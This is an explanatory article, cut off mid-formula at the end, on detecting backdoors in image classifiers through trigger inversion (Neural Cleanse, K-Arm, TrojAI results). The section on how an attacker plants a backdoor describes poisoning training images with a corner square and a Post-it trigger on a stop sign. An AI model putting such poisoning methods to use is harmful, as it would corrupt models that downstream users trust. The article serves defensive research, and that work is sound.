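# Trigger inversion for backdoor detection: how Neural Cleanse and its successors use trigger size to find target labels

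## Backdoors in image classifiers and the task of a model scanner

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model classifies ordinary images normally, but when the trigger is present, it outputs a label that an attacker chose in advance, called the target label, whatever the image shows. For example, a face-recognition system with a backdoor might identify anyone wearing a certain sticker as the same employee.

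Trigger inversion is a way of looking for backdoors in a trained model. A scanner picks a label and searches, by optimisation, for a pattern that makes the model output that label. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues turned this search into a detector by comparing pattern sizes across labels. They reasoned that if somebody has planted a backdoor leading to a label, the pattern needed to reach that label should be much smaller than the patterns needed to reach the others. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judged trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection contests.

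### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each label. MNIST, a widely used dataset of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a classifier for it takes 784 numbers and returns ten scores, one for each digit. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write the function as F_Θ: ℝᴺ → ℝᴹ, where N is the number of pixel values, M is the number of labels, and Θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The scores behave like probabilities, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

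Training is supervised, which means every training image comes with a correct label. The training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's answers match those labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on images they kept out of training, and its accuracy is the share of these it labels correctly.

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The points that the model labels "7" form one region of that space, the points it labels "4" form another, and changing the model's answer means moving a point across a boundary between regions. The regions fill the whole space, so the model also assigns labels to static and to pictures no camera would take, even though it had no training examples of them, and an attacker can make use of these parts of the space.

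### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model, and a user who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. In both cases, a stranger controls the training and the recipient sees only the result.

The attack needs very little skill. The attacker chooses a target label, such as "4", and a trigger, such as a small white square in the bottom right corner. They stamp the square on a random subset of the training images, change the labels of those images to "4", and train the model with the usual algorithm. Training then finds weights that fit both the thousands of ordinary digits with correct labels and the assorted stamped digits labeled "4". When Gu and colleagues inspected the first layer of two of their digit models, they found filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

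Wang and colleagues used the white square in the version they built to test their detector. The original digit experiments used a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the same corner. Gu and colleagues also attacked a more realistic system, a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. They stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

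The standard measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. A competent attacker wants a high success rate and unchanged accuracy on clean images, which lack the trigger. Wang and colleagues achieved both on four tasks by poisoning between 10% and 20% of the training inputs. For comparison, they also trained a clean version of each model with the same settings.

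| Task | Labels | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, with backdoor | Clean accuracy, clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |

Those are fairly high poisoning rates. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that researchers most often use rates of 1% and 5%. They also complained that BadNets, by then eight years old, was still among the attacks that defenders test against most.

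Backdoors differ in which source labels they affect. The source label of a triggered image is its true label before the trigger was added. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues trained a model for each of the 90 ordered pairs of digits, with a single-target backdoor that turned one source label into one target label. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor more broadly, as one that sends images of every other label to the target. Reese and colleagues call the broad kind of trigger global and the narrow kind class-conditional. The basic form of Neural Cleanse looks for global triggers.

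### Why a good test score proves nothing

A customer who receives one of these models will probably measure its accuracy on some of their own images. That test cannot find the backdoor, because none of the images contains the trigger. Gu and colleagues ensured this for their digits by checking that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean image. Wang and colleagues likewise chose a square whose shape and colour would not occur naturally in any input.

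The customer has no clean version of the model to compare with, so the small drop in accuracy is hard to notice. The largest drop in the table is 2.62 percentage points, on PubFig, or about 17 extra mistakes on 650 test photographs. The backdoored model's accuracy there is 95.69%, which looks decent on its own. In the original digit experiments, backdoored models' error on clean images was at most 0.17 points above that of a clean model, and for some backdoors it was slightly below.

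A cleverer idea is to look at which mistakes the model makes. A backdoor might cause the model to misclassify clean images as the target label unusually often. An earlier paper on attacks had suggested checking for this as a defence. Wang and colleagues tried it, and it consistently failed on their traffic-sign model.

The customer also cannot realistically find the trigger by trial and error. Sixteen pixels with 256 grey levels each allow 2 to the power of 128 different patches, even for a single position and shape. Any workable search has to use the model itself as a guide.

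### Two things that resemble a trigger

Attackers can fool an image classifier without tampering with it by using adversarial examples. These are images altered, often too faintly for a person to see, so that the model misclassifies them. To make one, the attacker starts from a particular image and computes a change that moves it across a nearby decision boundary. Wang and colleagues distinguish this change, which does nothing on other images, from the trigger of a backdoor planted in the model, which works on many images.

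Adversarial changes need not be specific to one image, which weakens the distinction between them and backdoors. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single faint pattern that would change a network's label for most images when added to them. In symbols, they wanted one vector v, below a set size, such that k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most images x, where k(x) is the label the model gives to x. They found such vectors for all six networks they tried, though nobody had tampered with the networks. When no pixel value could change by more than 10, on images whose largest value averages about 250, one pattern per network changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 validation images.

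*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) notes that the only technical difference between universal perturbations and adversarial perturbations made for individual inputs is that a universal perturbation uses one vector for all inputs. It also studies targeted universal perturbations, which push images towards a label chosen beforehand. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that even their untargeted perturbations pushed most images into a handful of "dominant" labels. They suspected that these labels take up large regions of image space.

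So a clean model may well have a fixed pattern that sends most images to one label, just as a trigger does. One difference is how the two arise. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in models that nobody meant to corrupt, whereas a backdoor exists because somebody trained it into the model. They add that backdoors would still be possible if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat them specially.

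A scanner has only the finished model, so it can't see how a trigger got there and has to judge it by its form. The universal perturbations of 2016 make a slight change across the whole picture, while the white square overwrites about a dozen and a half pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. Measuring compactness will find planted triggers if they are reliably more compact than anything in a clean model. Otherwise, a scanner will raise false alarms or miss attacks. Reese and colleagues encountered this problem on a large scale, and write that a patch that causes strong misclassification could be either a planted trigger or an adversarial example. The TrojAI test team therefore tried to widen the gap between the two by making its models reasonably robust to adversarial examples, but confusion between them still troubled the contests throughout.

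### What the scanner has, and what it must find out

A model scanner works after training. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed belong to this stage. They call this stage the worst case for the defender because the attack has already succeeded. It is also the common case in practice, because organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

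Neural Cleanse assumes that the scanner has the trained model, including its weights, a set of correctly labelled clean images, and enough computing power to run the model many times. With the weights, the scanner can compute how a small change in each pixel would affect each score, and use this to guide its search. Abad and colleagues describe access to such images as a standard assumption in the field. Wang and colleagues used training images in their main experiments, but they report that test images work about as well.

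Unlike the attacker, the scanner has no poisoned images, no description of the trigger, and no information about which label is the target or whether the model has a backdoor.

A model scanner must work out whether the model contains a backdoor, which label the backdoor leads to, and what the trigger looks like. Wang and colleagues call the first two tasks "detecting" and the third "identifying", but all three are worth separating because a method can succeed at one without the others. Some TrojAI teams, for instance, trained a second model to estimate the probability of a backdoor from the weights of suspect models. This can be fast and accurate, but it yields no trigger that could be stamped on an image to confirm the result. A scanner may also name the right label but recover a pattern that looks little like the attacker's trigger. Recovering the trigger matters most to a defender who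 wants to repair the model, since repair methods can use the recovered pattern to train the model to ignore it.

A supervised classifier has a fixed list of labels, and if it has a global backdoor, the target is on that list. The scanner does not know which label to suspect, but it can try them all, whether there are ten (digits), 43 (German traffic signs) or 1,283 (YouTube Face). If a trigger works from only one source label, the candidates are pairs of source and target labels. There are more of these, but still a finite number, such as 90 for ten digits.

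The list also lets the scanner compare labels with each other. A twelve-pixel pattern means little alone, because nobody knows in advance how small a pattern a clean model of this kind would allow. If the other nine digits need patterns many times larger, the twelve-pixel pattern looks suspicious. The uninfected labels serve as a control group with the same architecture and training. This requires most labels to be free of backdoors, which Wang and colleagues assume on the grounds that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not plant many. A short list is a poor control group, and a model with two labels allows only one comparison.

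Scanning a language model that writes free text requires a different approach, because there is no list of labels to go through. In one TrojAI contest, the attackers' targets were random sentences of five to twenty words, and no scanner can run a separate search for every possible sentence.

Neural Cleanse works in three steps. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to clean images of all the other labels. It then measures how much of the image each pattern overwrites. Finally, it runs an outlier test on these sizes and flags any label whose pattern is abnormally small.

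## How a trigger is recovered for one label

For each candidate label, Neural Cleanse runs a search that works much like training. Training adjusts the model's weights while the images stay fixed, but this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the trigger.

### Writing a trigger as numbers

Wang and colleagues describe a trigger with two arrays. The pattern, written Δ, holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask, written m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern overwrites the image there. Stamping the trigger on an image x produces a new image x′:

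x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The formula applies to each pixel separately. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern, and values in between blend the two. If a pixel has a red value of 100 and the pattern has 240 there, a mask value of 0.25 gives 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 240 = 135.

The red, green and blue channels of a pixel share one mask value, so a pixel counts once towards the size of the trigger even if all three channels change. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the format of the German traffic signs, therefore has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values, and the search has to set all 4,096.

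Earlier attacks used masks containing only zeros and ones. The mask for the white square in the traffic-sign model, for instance, has 16 ones and 1,008 zeros. Searching only such masks would be hard, since there are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose 16 pixels out of 1,024. The search would also have little guidance, because a pixel that jumps from 0 to 1 provides no slope to follow. With a continuous mask, the scanner can compute how much the model's output would change if the mask rose very slightly at each pixel. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing such slopes in a neural network, does this for all 4,096 numbers in one pass.

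The mask and colour values also have to stay in range, since a mask value of 1.3 or a negative brightness would be meaningless. In *visualizer.py*, the program behind the paper, Wang (2018) lets the optimiser work on unrestricted numbers and uses tanh, an S-shaped function, to map them to the range 0 to 1 for the mask and 0 to 255 for the colours.

### Two competing goals

The trigger should make the model output the candidate label, and it should be small. Wang and colleagues combine these goals in one quantity to minimise over a set X of clean images:

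min over m and Δ:  ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|,  for x in X

Here, y is the candidate label, f(x′) is the model's output on the stamped image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy. For a single image, ℓ is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to y. It is 4.6 when p is 1%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 0.01 when p is 99%, so the loss is large when p is near zero and falls little further once the label has flipped.

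|m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values and serves as the trigger size. Sixteen fully overwritten pixels have a size of 16, but so do 160 pixels overwritten by a tenth each. The colours in Δ cost nothing. A pixel can take any colour, and only the strength with which it covers the image adds to the size.

If the search minimized only the cross-entropy, nothing would keep the patch small, and it could replace the whole photograph with a picture that has the candidate label. Minimizing only the size term would shrink the mask to zero and leave the image unchanged.

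The weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes each unit of mask. Lowering one pixel's mask value by 0.1 reduces the size term by 0.1 × λ, which lowers the total loss as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than that. The optimization therefore fades out pixels that contribute nothing to the misclassification and keeps those whose removal would raise the cross-entropy by more than it reduces the size term.

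The right value of λ, the weight on the size term, is not known in advance. If λ is too high, the mask shrinks to almost nothing before a trigger forms, and if it is too low, the search ends with a large, diffuse mask. The right value also depends on the image format, because the size term sums over 1,024 pixels for a traffic sign and 50,176 for a 224 by 224 face photograph.

### Raising and lowering the price

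Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images flip to the candidate label. They found that detection did not depend much on this exact threshold. The paper does not spell out the adjustment, but the code does. In outline, the loop for one label is:

```
λ ← 0;  best ← none
repeat, up to a maximum number of steps:
    for each batch of 32 clean images x:
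        x′ ← (1 − m)·x + m·Δ
        loss ← cross-entropy(f(x′), candidate) + λ·sum(m)
        change m and Δ with Adam to lower the loss
    success ← share of this step's images labelled candidate
    if success ≥ 99% and sum(m) < size of best:
        best ← (m, Δ)
    if best shrank by at most 1% in each of the last 20 steps
       and λ has gone both up and down:
        stop
    after 10 steps in a row with success ≥ 99%:
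        if λ = 0: λ ← initial value;  otherwise: λ ← 1.5·λ
    after 10 steps in a row with success < 99%:
        λ ← λ / 1.84
return best, or the latest (m, Δ) if there is no best
```

The search starts with λ at zero, so it accepts a pattern of any size that flips the images to the target label. Once the pattern has worked for ten steps, the search raises λ above zero, which penalizes larger patterns. It then increases λ by half each time the pattern works for another ten steps. When λ gets too high, success drops below 99%, and after ten such steps in a row the search lowers λ again.

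The search lowers the weight on trigger size faster than it raises it. Wang's code multiplies the weight by 1.5 to raise it and divides it by 1.5 to the power of 1.5, or about 1.84, to lower it. A comment in the code describes the downward factor as the square root of the upward one, which would be about 1.22, so anyone who reimplements the method from the comment will get a slightly different search.

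Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, updates m and Δ. Plain gradient descent moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to the slope. Adam keeps a running average of each number's recent slopes and another of their squares, and uses the second to scale the first, so that numbers with small slopes still change at a useful rate. Wang's settings give the newest slope half the weight in the first average and its square a tenth of the weight in the second. Whoever runs the code chooses the learning rate, the maximum number of steps and the first non-zero λ.

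The stopping rule requires λ to have gone both up and down, which ensures that the search has shrunk the trigger past the point where it fails and then come back. It also requires 20 steps with little progress, measured by comparing each step with the one before. A trigger that shrinks by half a per cent per step therefore counts as stalled, even though it loses nearly 10% of its size over those 20 steps.

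### One image in the loop

This example uses a 32 by 32 pixel photograph of a stop sign and a model with a backdoor that makes it classify any sign with a white 4 by 4 pixel square in the bottom right corner as a speed limit. The candidate label is "speed limit". The numbers that follow are made up for illustration, except the last one.

Suppose every mask value starts at 0.5 and every colour at mid-grey. The trigger size is then 512, and the stamped stop sign looks washed out. The model gives "speed limit" a probability of 2%, so the cross-entropy is 3.9, which is the whole loss because λ is 0. The slopes are steepest in the bottom right corner, where brighter colours and a stronger mask would both raise the probability. After a few steps, the corner is nearly white, with mask values around 0.9. The model now classifies this photograph and almost all the others as speed limits, and the cross-entropy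 is down to 0.01. The trigger size is still about 500 because the loss doesn't penalise size when λ is 0.

Ten successful steps later, λ takes its initial value, say 0.001. The size term now adds 0.5 to the loss, fifty times as much as the cross-entropy. Lowering the mask from 0.5 to 0.4 at a pixel in the middle of the sign reduces the size term by 0.0001 and barely changes the model's output, so the mask falls there. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 at a corner pixel reduces the size term by the same amount but adds, say, 0.002 to the cross-entropy, so the mask stays high there. The stop sign gradually reappears from under the grey as the mask size drops to 40.

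The trigger keeps working, so λ rises to 0.0015 and then to 0.00225. At that value, even the corner pixels' mask values begin to fall. The trigger's size drops to 13, and success slips to 96%. After ten steps with success too low, λ drops to about 0.0012, the corner mask values rise again, and success passes 99% at a size just under 15. In the finished trigger, a corner pixel has a mask value of 0.95 and a pattern value of 250, which changes an original red value of 90 to 242. A pixel in the middle, with a mask value of 0.01, changes by a level or two at most. The loop ends when it stops finding smaller successful triggers. In the real experiment on traffic signs, the recovered trigger had a size of 14.71, compared with 16 for the planted square.

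### How many clean images the search needs

Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of each test set and used the other half to measure how well the recovered triggers worked on new images. For the PubFig faces, that left 325 photographs of 65 people for the search, or about five per person. The method still distinguished all their infected models from the clean ones. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a later scanner, K-Arm, on the same kind of search, and they assume fewer than 20 clean images per label.

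With few images, the search can find a pattern that works on those images but on few others. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, ran the Neural Cleanse search with 50 images at a time from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and required 90% success on those images. The recovered triggers worked on only 42% of photographs not used in the search, averaged over eight pairs of labels. These models were clean, and a planted trigger would probably work much better on new images.

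### The search always returns something

The search also recovers a trigger for an uninfected label. If the mask is 1 everywhere and the pattern is a typical picture of the label, every stamped image becomes that picture, and the model will normally assign it that label. So some trigger works for any label the model can recognise. For a traffic sign, this trigger has a size of 1,024, but the search can usually find a smaller one that leaves most of the original image in place. If no pattern reaches a 99% success rate, the code still returns the mask from the last step, so users should check the success rate before interpreting the size.

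A recovered trigger is also not necessarily the smallest one. Gradient descent can end up in a local optimum, where every small change makes the result worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. The recovered size is therefore an upper bound on the smallest size that works. If a mask of size 60 flips 99% of the images, the smallest mask that does so has a size of at most 60, and it could be far smaller. If this happens for the true target label, the recovered size will be too large, and the label may look ordinary.

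The size of the planted trigger is another upper bound, and the search often finds a smaller trigger. For the digit model, Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger of size 12.00, compared with 16 for the planted square, and for PubFig they recovered one of size 171, compared with 576. They suggest that the model may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour during training, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

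The stamping formula makes local optima likely. Changing a pixel's colour in the pattern affects the stamped image in proportion to the mask value there, and changing the mask value affects it in proportion to Δ − x, the difference between the pattern and the original image. If a pixel belongs to the real trigger but its colour in the pattern is wrong early in the search, covering the image with that colour does not help, so the mask value falls. The gradient for the colour then shrinks too, and the search becomes less likely to correct the colour. Tao and colleagues attribute the method's difficulties to this multiplication of mask and pattern. When they plotted the loss around the optimum along two random directions, they saw several separate dips.

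They also found that the search leaves behind many small mask values. In a clean model for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten labels, they looked for a trigger that makes the model classify planes as dogs. The Neural Cleanse search found one that changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of the test images. Many of the mask values were below 0.1. Success dropped quickly when the researchers zeroed the smallest values to leave only 150 changed pixels, even though those values had looked like leftovers. A different search that uses no mask found a trigger for the same pair that changed 39 pixels and succeeded 83% of the time.

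This comparison exaggerates the problem a little, because Tao and colleagues count changed pixels, while Neural Cleanse adds up mask values. Seven hundred pixels with a mask value of 0.05 each have a total size of only 35. Still, the original search missed a much better trigger, one that changes far fewer pixels and works more often.

The search can also fail to recover a planted trigger. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran the original code on models with a plain patch covering 3.5% of the image. The patch worked nearly every time, so a trigger of about 36 pixels existed. But in networks with 100 layers or more, the search often returned something unlike the patch. Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes it harder to trace the output back to particular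 pixels.

### Why planted triggers are easy to reach

Reese and colleagues report one TrojAI team's explanation for why the search finds planted triggers as often as it does, despite all these ways to get stuck. In backdoored models, the output often changes slowly around images that contain the trigger. If a model labels an image "speed limit" when it contains the exact white square, it will probably also give that label a higher score when the square is slightly grey or has a pixel missing.

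Gradient descent can find the trigger because a partly formed trigger already raises the probability of the target label a little, and each improvement raises it further. Following the gradient therefore leads towards the trigger even from some distance away. If the backdoor responded only to an exact match, the loss would be flat almost everywhere, and the gradient would not help until the search was already very close to the trigger.

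The recovered triggers fit this explanation. In the models for colour images, Wang and colleagues found that the recovered triggers contained many non-white pixels, although the planted square was pure white. They still worked in more than 97.5% of cases, so these backdoors tolerate some error in the colour.

Tao and colleagues are less optimistic about how easy the loss is to search. They speculate that backdoored models are less linear than clean ones, because they must learn the poisoned examples as well as the ordinary ones, and that a search needs a smoother loss function to avoid getting stuck. Both views could be right, since the loss may slope gently near the trigger and still be rugged further out, where the search begins. The trigger would then be easy to find eventually but hard to spot in the first few steps, which matters a great deal for attempts to save time.

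### What a full scan costs

Neural Cleanse runs the whole loop once per label. On the YouTube Face model, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. A full scan of their largest face-recognition models, which have 2,622 labels and use images of 224 by 224 pixels, could take up to 17 days, or a little over nine minutes per label. Tao and colleagues later measured about nine minutes for a single ImageNet trigger.

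The searches for different labels are independent, so ten graphics cards can do the work in about a tenth of the time. The total computation stays the same and grows in proportion to the number of labels. Looking for backdoors that work from only one source label takes far more computation. A model with 23 labels has 506 ordered pairs of source and target labels to search, and Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish searching a model of that size from the TrojAI contests within 15 hours.

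### Stopping early

Wang and colleagues noticed that the search finds a rough solution in its first few iterations and spends most of the remaining time refining it, so they dropped most labels early. After each iteration, they ranked all 1,283 YouTube Face labels by current trigger size and compared the 100 labels with the smallest triggers to the 100 from the previous iteration. After about ten iterations, the two lists shared around 80 labels, and most of the remaining changes were near the bottom of the list. The infected label's rank settled after about 12 iterations.

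Their rule ends the first phase once consecutive lists have shared more than 50 labels for ten iterations. The first phase took 35 minutes. They then ran the full search on the 100 leading labels and another 100 picked at random, which took 44 minutes. They included the random labels because the leading ones were selected for their small triggers, and the outlier test requires a measure of how much trigger size varies among ordinary labels. The whole scan took 1.3 hours, a 75% reduction, and still flagged the infected label.

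The code has a setting for this shortened search. Normally λ starts at zero, so nothing pushes the mask to shrink at first, and the early sizes would be fairly uninformative. For early detection, Wang recommends starting λ at its initial non-zero value, so that the search penalizes mask size from the first step.

The shortcut works only if the target label has one of the smallest triggers when the first phase ends. This was true of the YouTube Face model, but that was one model with a simple trigger. Shen and colleagues tested the same idea, which they call pre-selection, on more than 3,000 models from the first four TrojAI contests, and it classified only 58% of them correctly on average. Some of that failure has other causes, since even the full search classified only 72% correctly in the first contest. But they also show a model with 14 labels where the target label's trigger was still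 larger than most others after ten steps. Pre-selection kept only the five labels with the smallest triggers, so it discarded the target label.

### K-Arm: deciding again after every round

K-Arm can switch between labels as it runs, instead of committing to a choice early. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In K-Arm, each label is a machine, and a play is a short run of optimisation. To also find backdoors with a single source label, K-Arm treats each pair of labels as another machine.

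A round of K-Arm works on one label until it finds a smaller trigger than before that still succeeds at least 99% of the time, or gives up after ten passes through the images. Every label first gets two rounds as a warm-up. After that, the scanner chooses one label for each round. With probability 0.3, it picks at random. Otherwise, it picks the label with the highest score:

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size

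The first term measures how fast the trigger has been shrinking, and the second how small it has become. (The formula in the paper has the subtraction the other way round, but the explanation beside it makes clear that Shen and colleagues want to reward shrinkage.) Early on, triggers are large and the second term is small, so the score depends mostly on speed. The second term is 20 for a trigger of size 5,000 and 333 for one of size 300. Later, when all the triggers shrink more slowly, the scanner concentrates on the smallest ones and tries to shrink them further. It stops when it finds a sufficiently small trigger or runs out of time.

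Two TrojAI models show why this helps. In model #15, the target label had the smallest trigger after the first round, so any method would have kept it. In model #18, the target label's trigger was very large after the first round and stayed larger than many others until round five. A scanner that kept only the labels with the smallest early triggers would have dropped it. K-Arm returned to it when the other labels' triggers had stopped shrinking, and its trigger then became clearly the smallest. Triggers for uninfected labels often shrink early and then stall, because there is no planted shortcut to find.

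The warm-up still visits every label, which is slow when there are thousands of pairs. Shen and colleagues therefore added a filter that needs no optimisation. They argue that a backdoored model learns to associate the target label with ordinary features of the poisoned images, so it gives that label a fairly high score even on clean images. For a backdoor that works from all labels, the filter keeps a candidate only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. On ImageNet, this cut the candidates from 1,000 to 20.

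The table compares these searches on models from the second TrojAI contest and on 14 ImageNet models, half of which had a patch backdoor that works on images of any label. Accuracy is the share of models that each method correctly classified as clean or backdoored.

| Search | TrojAI contest 2: time per model | TrojAI contest 2: accuracy | ImageNet: time per model | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
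| Neural Cleanse, all labels | over 8 hours | did not finish | 61 hours | 71% |
| Neural Cleanse with pre-selection | 62 minutes | 51% | 12 hours | 64% |
| K-Arm | 33 minutes | 76% | 5.3 hours | 88% |
| K-Arm with filter | 2.3 minutes | 75% | under 4 minutes | 100% |

Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cuts scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, a scanner that first searches for suspicious neurons. Much of the larger savings comes from the filter. On the ImageNet models, K-Arm without the filter took a little under half as long as pre-selection, and with the filter it took about 0.5% as long.

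K-Arm is also more accurate than a search that runs the full optimization for every label. Shen and colleagues suggest that the full search spends so long on uninfected labels that it eventually finds small triggers for some of them too, whereas K-Arm stops searching those labels once their triggers stop improving. K-Arm also uses a different final test, which compares the smallest trigger with a fixed size limit, so the accuracy figures do not isolate the effect of the scheduling.

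To see how often the early ranking is wrong, Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each of the four contests and tracked how the true target label ranked by trigger size. It had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models after the warm-up, and in about 90% after more rounds. In the remaining 10% or so, it never had the smallest trigger, however long the search ran. A longer warm-up would have been impractical because the models needed different numbers of rounds, and 20 rounds for every label would mean hundreds of passes through the images.

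## Why trigger size can serve as a distance between labels

Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small trigger as a sign of a backdoor. This inference depends on an inequality that follows from the definition of trigger size. It also depends on an assumption about uninfected labels, which only experiments can support.

### The bound and the gap

Let δ(∀→t) be the size of the smallest trigger that sends images of all other labels to label t, and let |T| be the size of a trigger T that an attacker has planted for t. Wang and colleagues start from this bound:

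δ(∀→t) ≤ |T|

The backdoor's trigger T is itself one of the triggers that send images to the target label t, so the smallest such trigger can't be larger than T. This holds for any network, dataset and method of planting the backdoor.

The bound holds only if T passes the same success test as the search. Neural Cleanse requires 99% success, but in three of the four models that Wang and colleagues poisoned, the planted square worked on only about 97% of images. The bound doesn't strictly cover those models, although their recovered triggers were still smaller than the planted ones. The bound also applies only to the smallest trigger that passes the test, and a search that gets stuck can return a trigger larger than T.

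The second claim is that every uninfected label i needs a much larger trigger:

δ(∀→t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(∀→i) for all i ≠ t

Wang and colleagues offer an intuition for treating trigger size as a distance between labels. An attacker will keep the trigger small to avoid notice, whereas moving all images into an uninfected label should take a large change because images of different labels differ in many ways. They illustrate this with three labels, A, B and C, laid out along a line. In a clean model, images of B and C have to move along the line to reach A. A backdoor adds a new direction, at right angles to the line, in which A's region lies close to every image, so a small change in that direction is enough to move any image into A.

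The definitions don't guarantee such a gap. It disappears if the attacker uses a large enough trigger, or if an uninfected label has a small natural trigger. But in all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues scanned, the infected label's trigger was much smaller than any uninfected label's. When they planted larger and larger square triggers in traffic-sign models, the gap closed at around 14 by 14 pixels.

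### A toy case

A simple model shows where the gap comes from. Suppose that for every image, the score of label t is 12 units below that of the leading label. Overwriting a pixel with the best possible colour reduces this deficit by a fixed amount, and overwriting it at half strength reduces it by half as much. In the clean model, the fixed amount is 0.2 units for every pixel. Reaching t therefore takes 12 / 0.2 = 60 fully overwritten pixels, so the trigger size is 60.

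Now suppose an attacker trains the model so that each of 16 pixels in the corner adds 1 unit to the score for t when it turns white. The smallest trigger that gains 12 units then overwrites 12 of those pixels. The trigger size for t falls from 60 to 12, while the other labels stay at 60.

The planted square provides 16 units, four more than required. The surplus helps the attacker because the trigger will also work on images that start further from t. The search only has to flip the images it was given, so the size penalty removes the surplus, and the recovered trigger is smaller than the planted one. The search can drop four pixels or keep all 16 at a mask value of 0.75, and both give a size of 12.

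In the toy case, the gap disappears if the attacker spreads the same 12 units over 60 pixels, because each pixel then contributes 0.2 units, like any other, and label t looks ordinary. And if a clean model happens to have ten pixels that each contribute 1.2 units to some label, that label has a trigger of size 10 without any attack. An infected label stands out to the extent that its trigger pixels contribute more than ordinary ones.

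Real networks are not linear, but Wang and colleagues' six models show the same shrinkage, to very different degrees:

| Model | Planted size | Recovered size | Recovered as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
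| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

The last two models come from a different attack, the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite chosen neurons inside the network as strongly as possible. For these models, the recovered triggers appear in a different part of the image from the planted ones. Wang and colleagues think that the attack also affects other neurons, so that many different patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest. Planting a trigger that covered 7% of the image therefore did not make the recovered trigger for the target label correspondingly large.

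### From hardness to class distance

Researchers were measuring distances between a model's labels before Neural Cleanse. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) made adversarial examples from handwritten digits by turning a few pixels fully bright, choosing different pixels for each image. They succeeded 97% of the time, and successful examples changed 32 of the 784 pixels on average. Some pairs of digits took far more pixels than others, so they wanted a measure of the distance between two classes that a defender could use to see which ones were most exposed.

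They called their measure hardness. For a source label s and a target label t, it is

H(s,t) = ∫ ε(s,t,τ) dτ

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. To estimate it, they ran the attack with nine different limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and added up the area under the resulting curve. Suppose, for example, that raising the limit lifts the success rate from 40% to 90%, and the average change from 2% to 4% of the pixels. That step adds 0.5 × 3% = 1.5% to the hardness.

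How hard it is to change one label into another depends on the direction. Images of the digit 1 were easy to turn into other digits, but other digits were very hard to turn into a 1. One likely reason is that this version of the attack could only add ink, so it could draw extra strokes on a 1 to make an 8 but couldn't erase strokes from an 8 to make a 1. Papernot and colleagues also tracked the model's scores during the attack. Harder pairs needed more change before the model stopped predicting the source label, but from there they needed about as much change as other pairs to reach the target.

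Since each image gets its own change, low hardness does not mean that any single pattern works on all images of a label. Neural Cleanse requires one shared pattern, and Wang and colleagues already describe the trigger sizes of uninfected labels as a proxy for how distinct the labels' images are. Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization* (2022), turned this into an explicit definition. The class distance from label a to label b is

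‖a → b‖ = min over T of E‖T(x) − x‖

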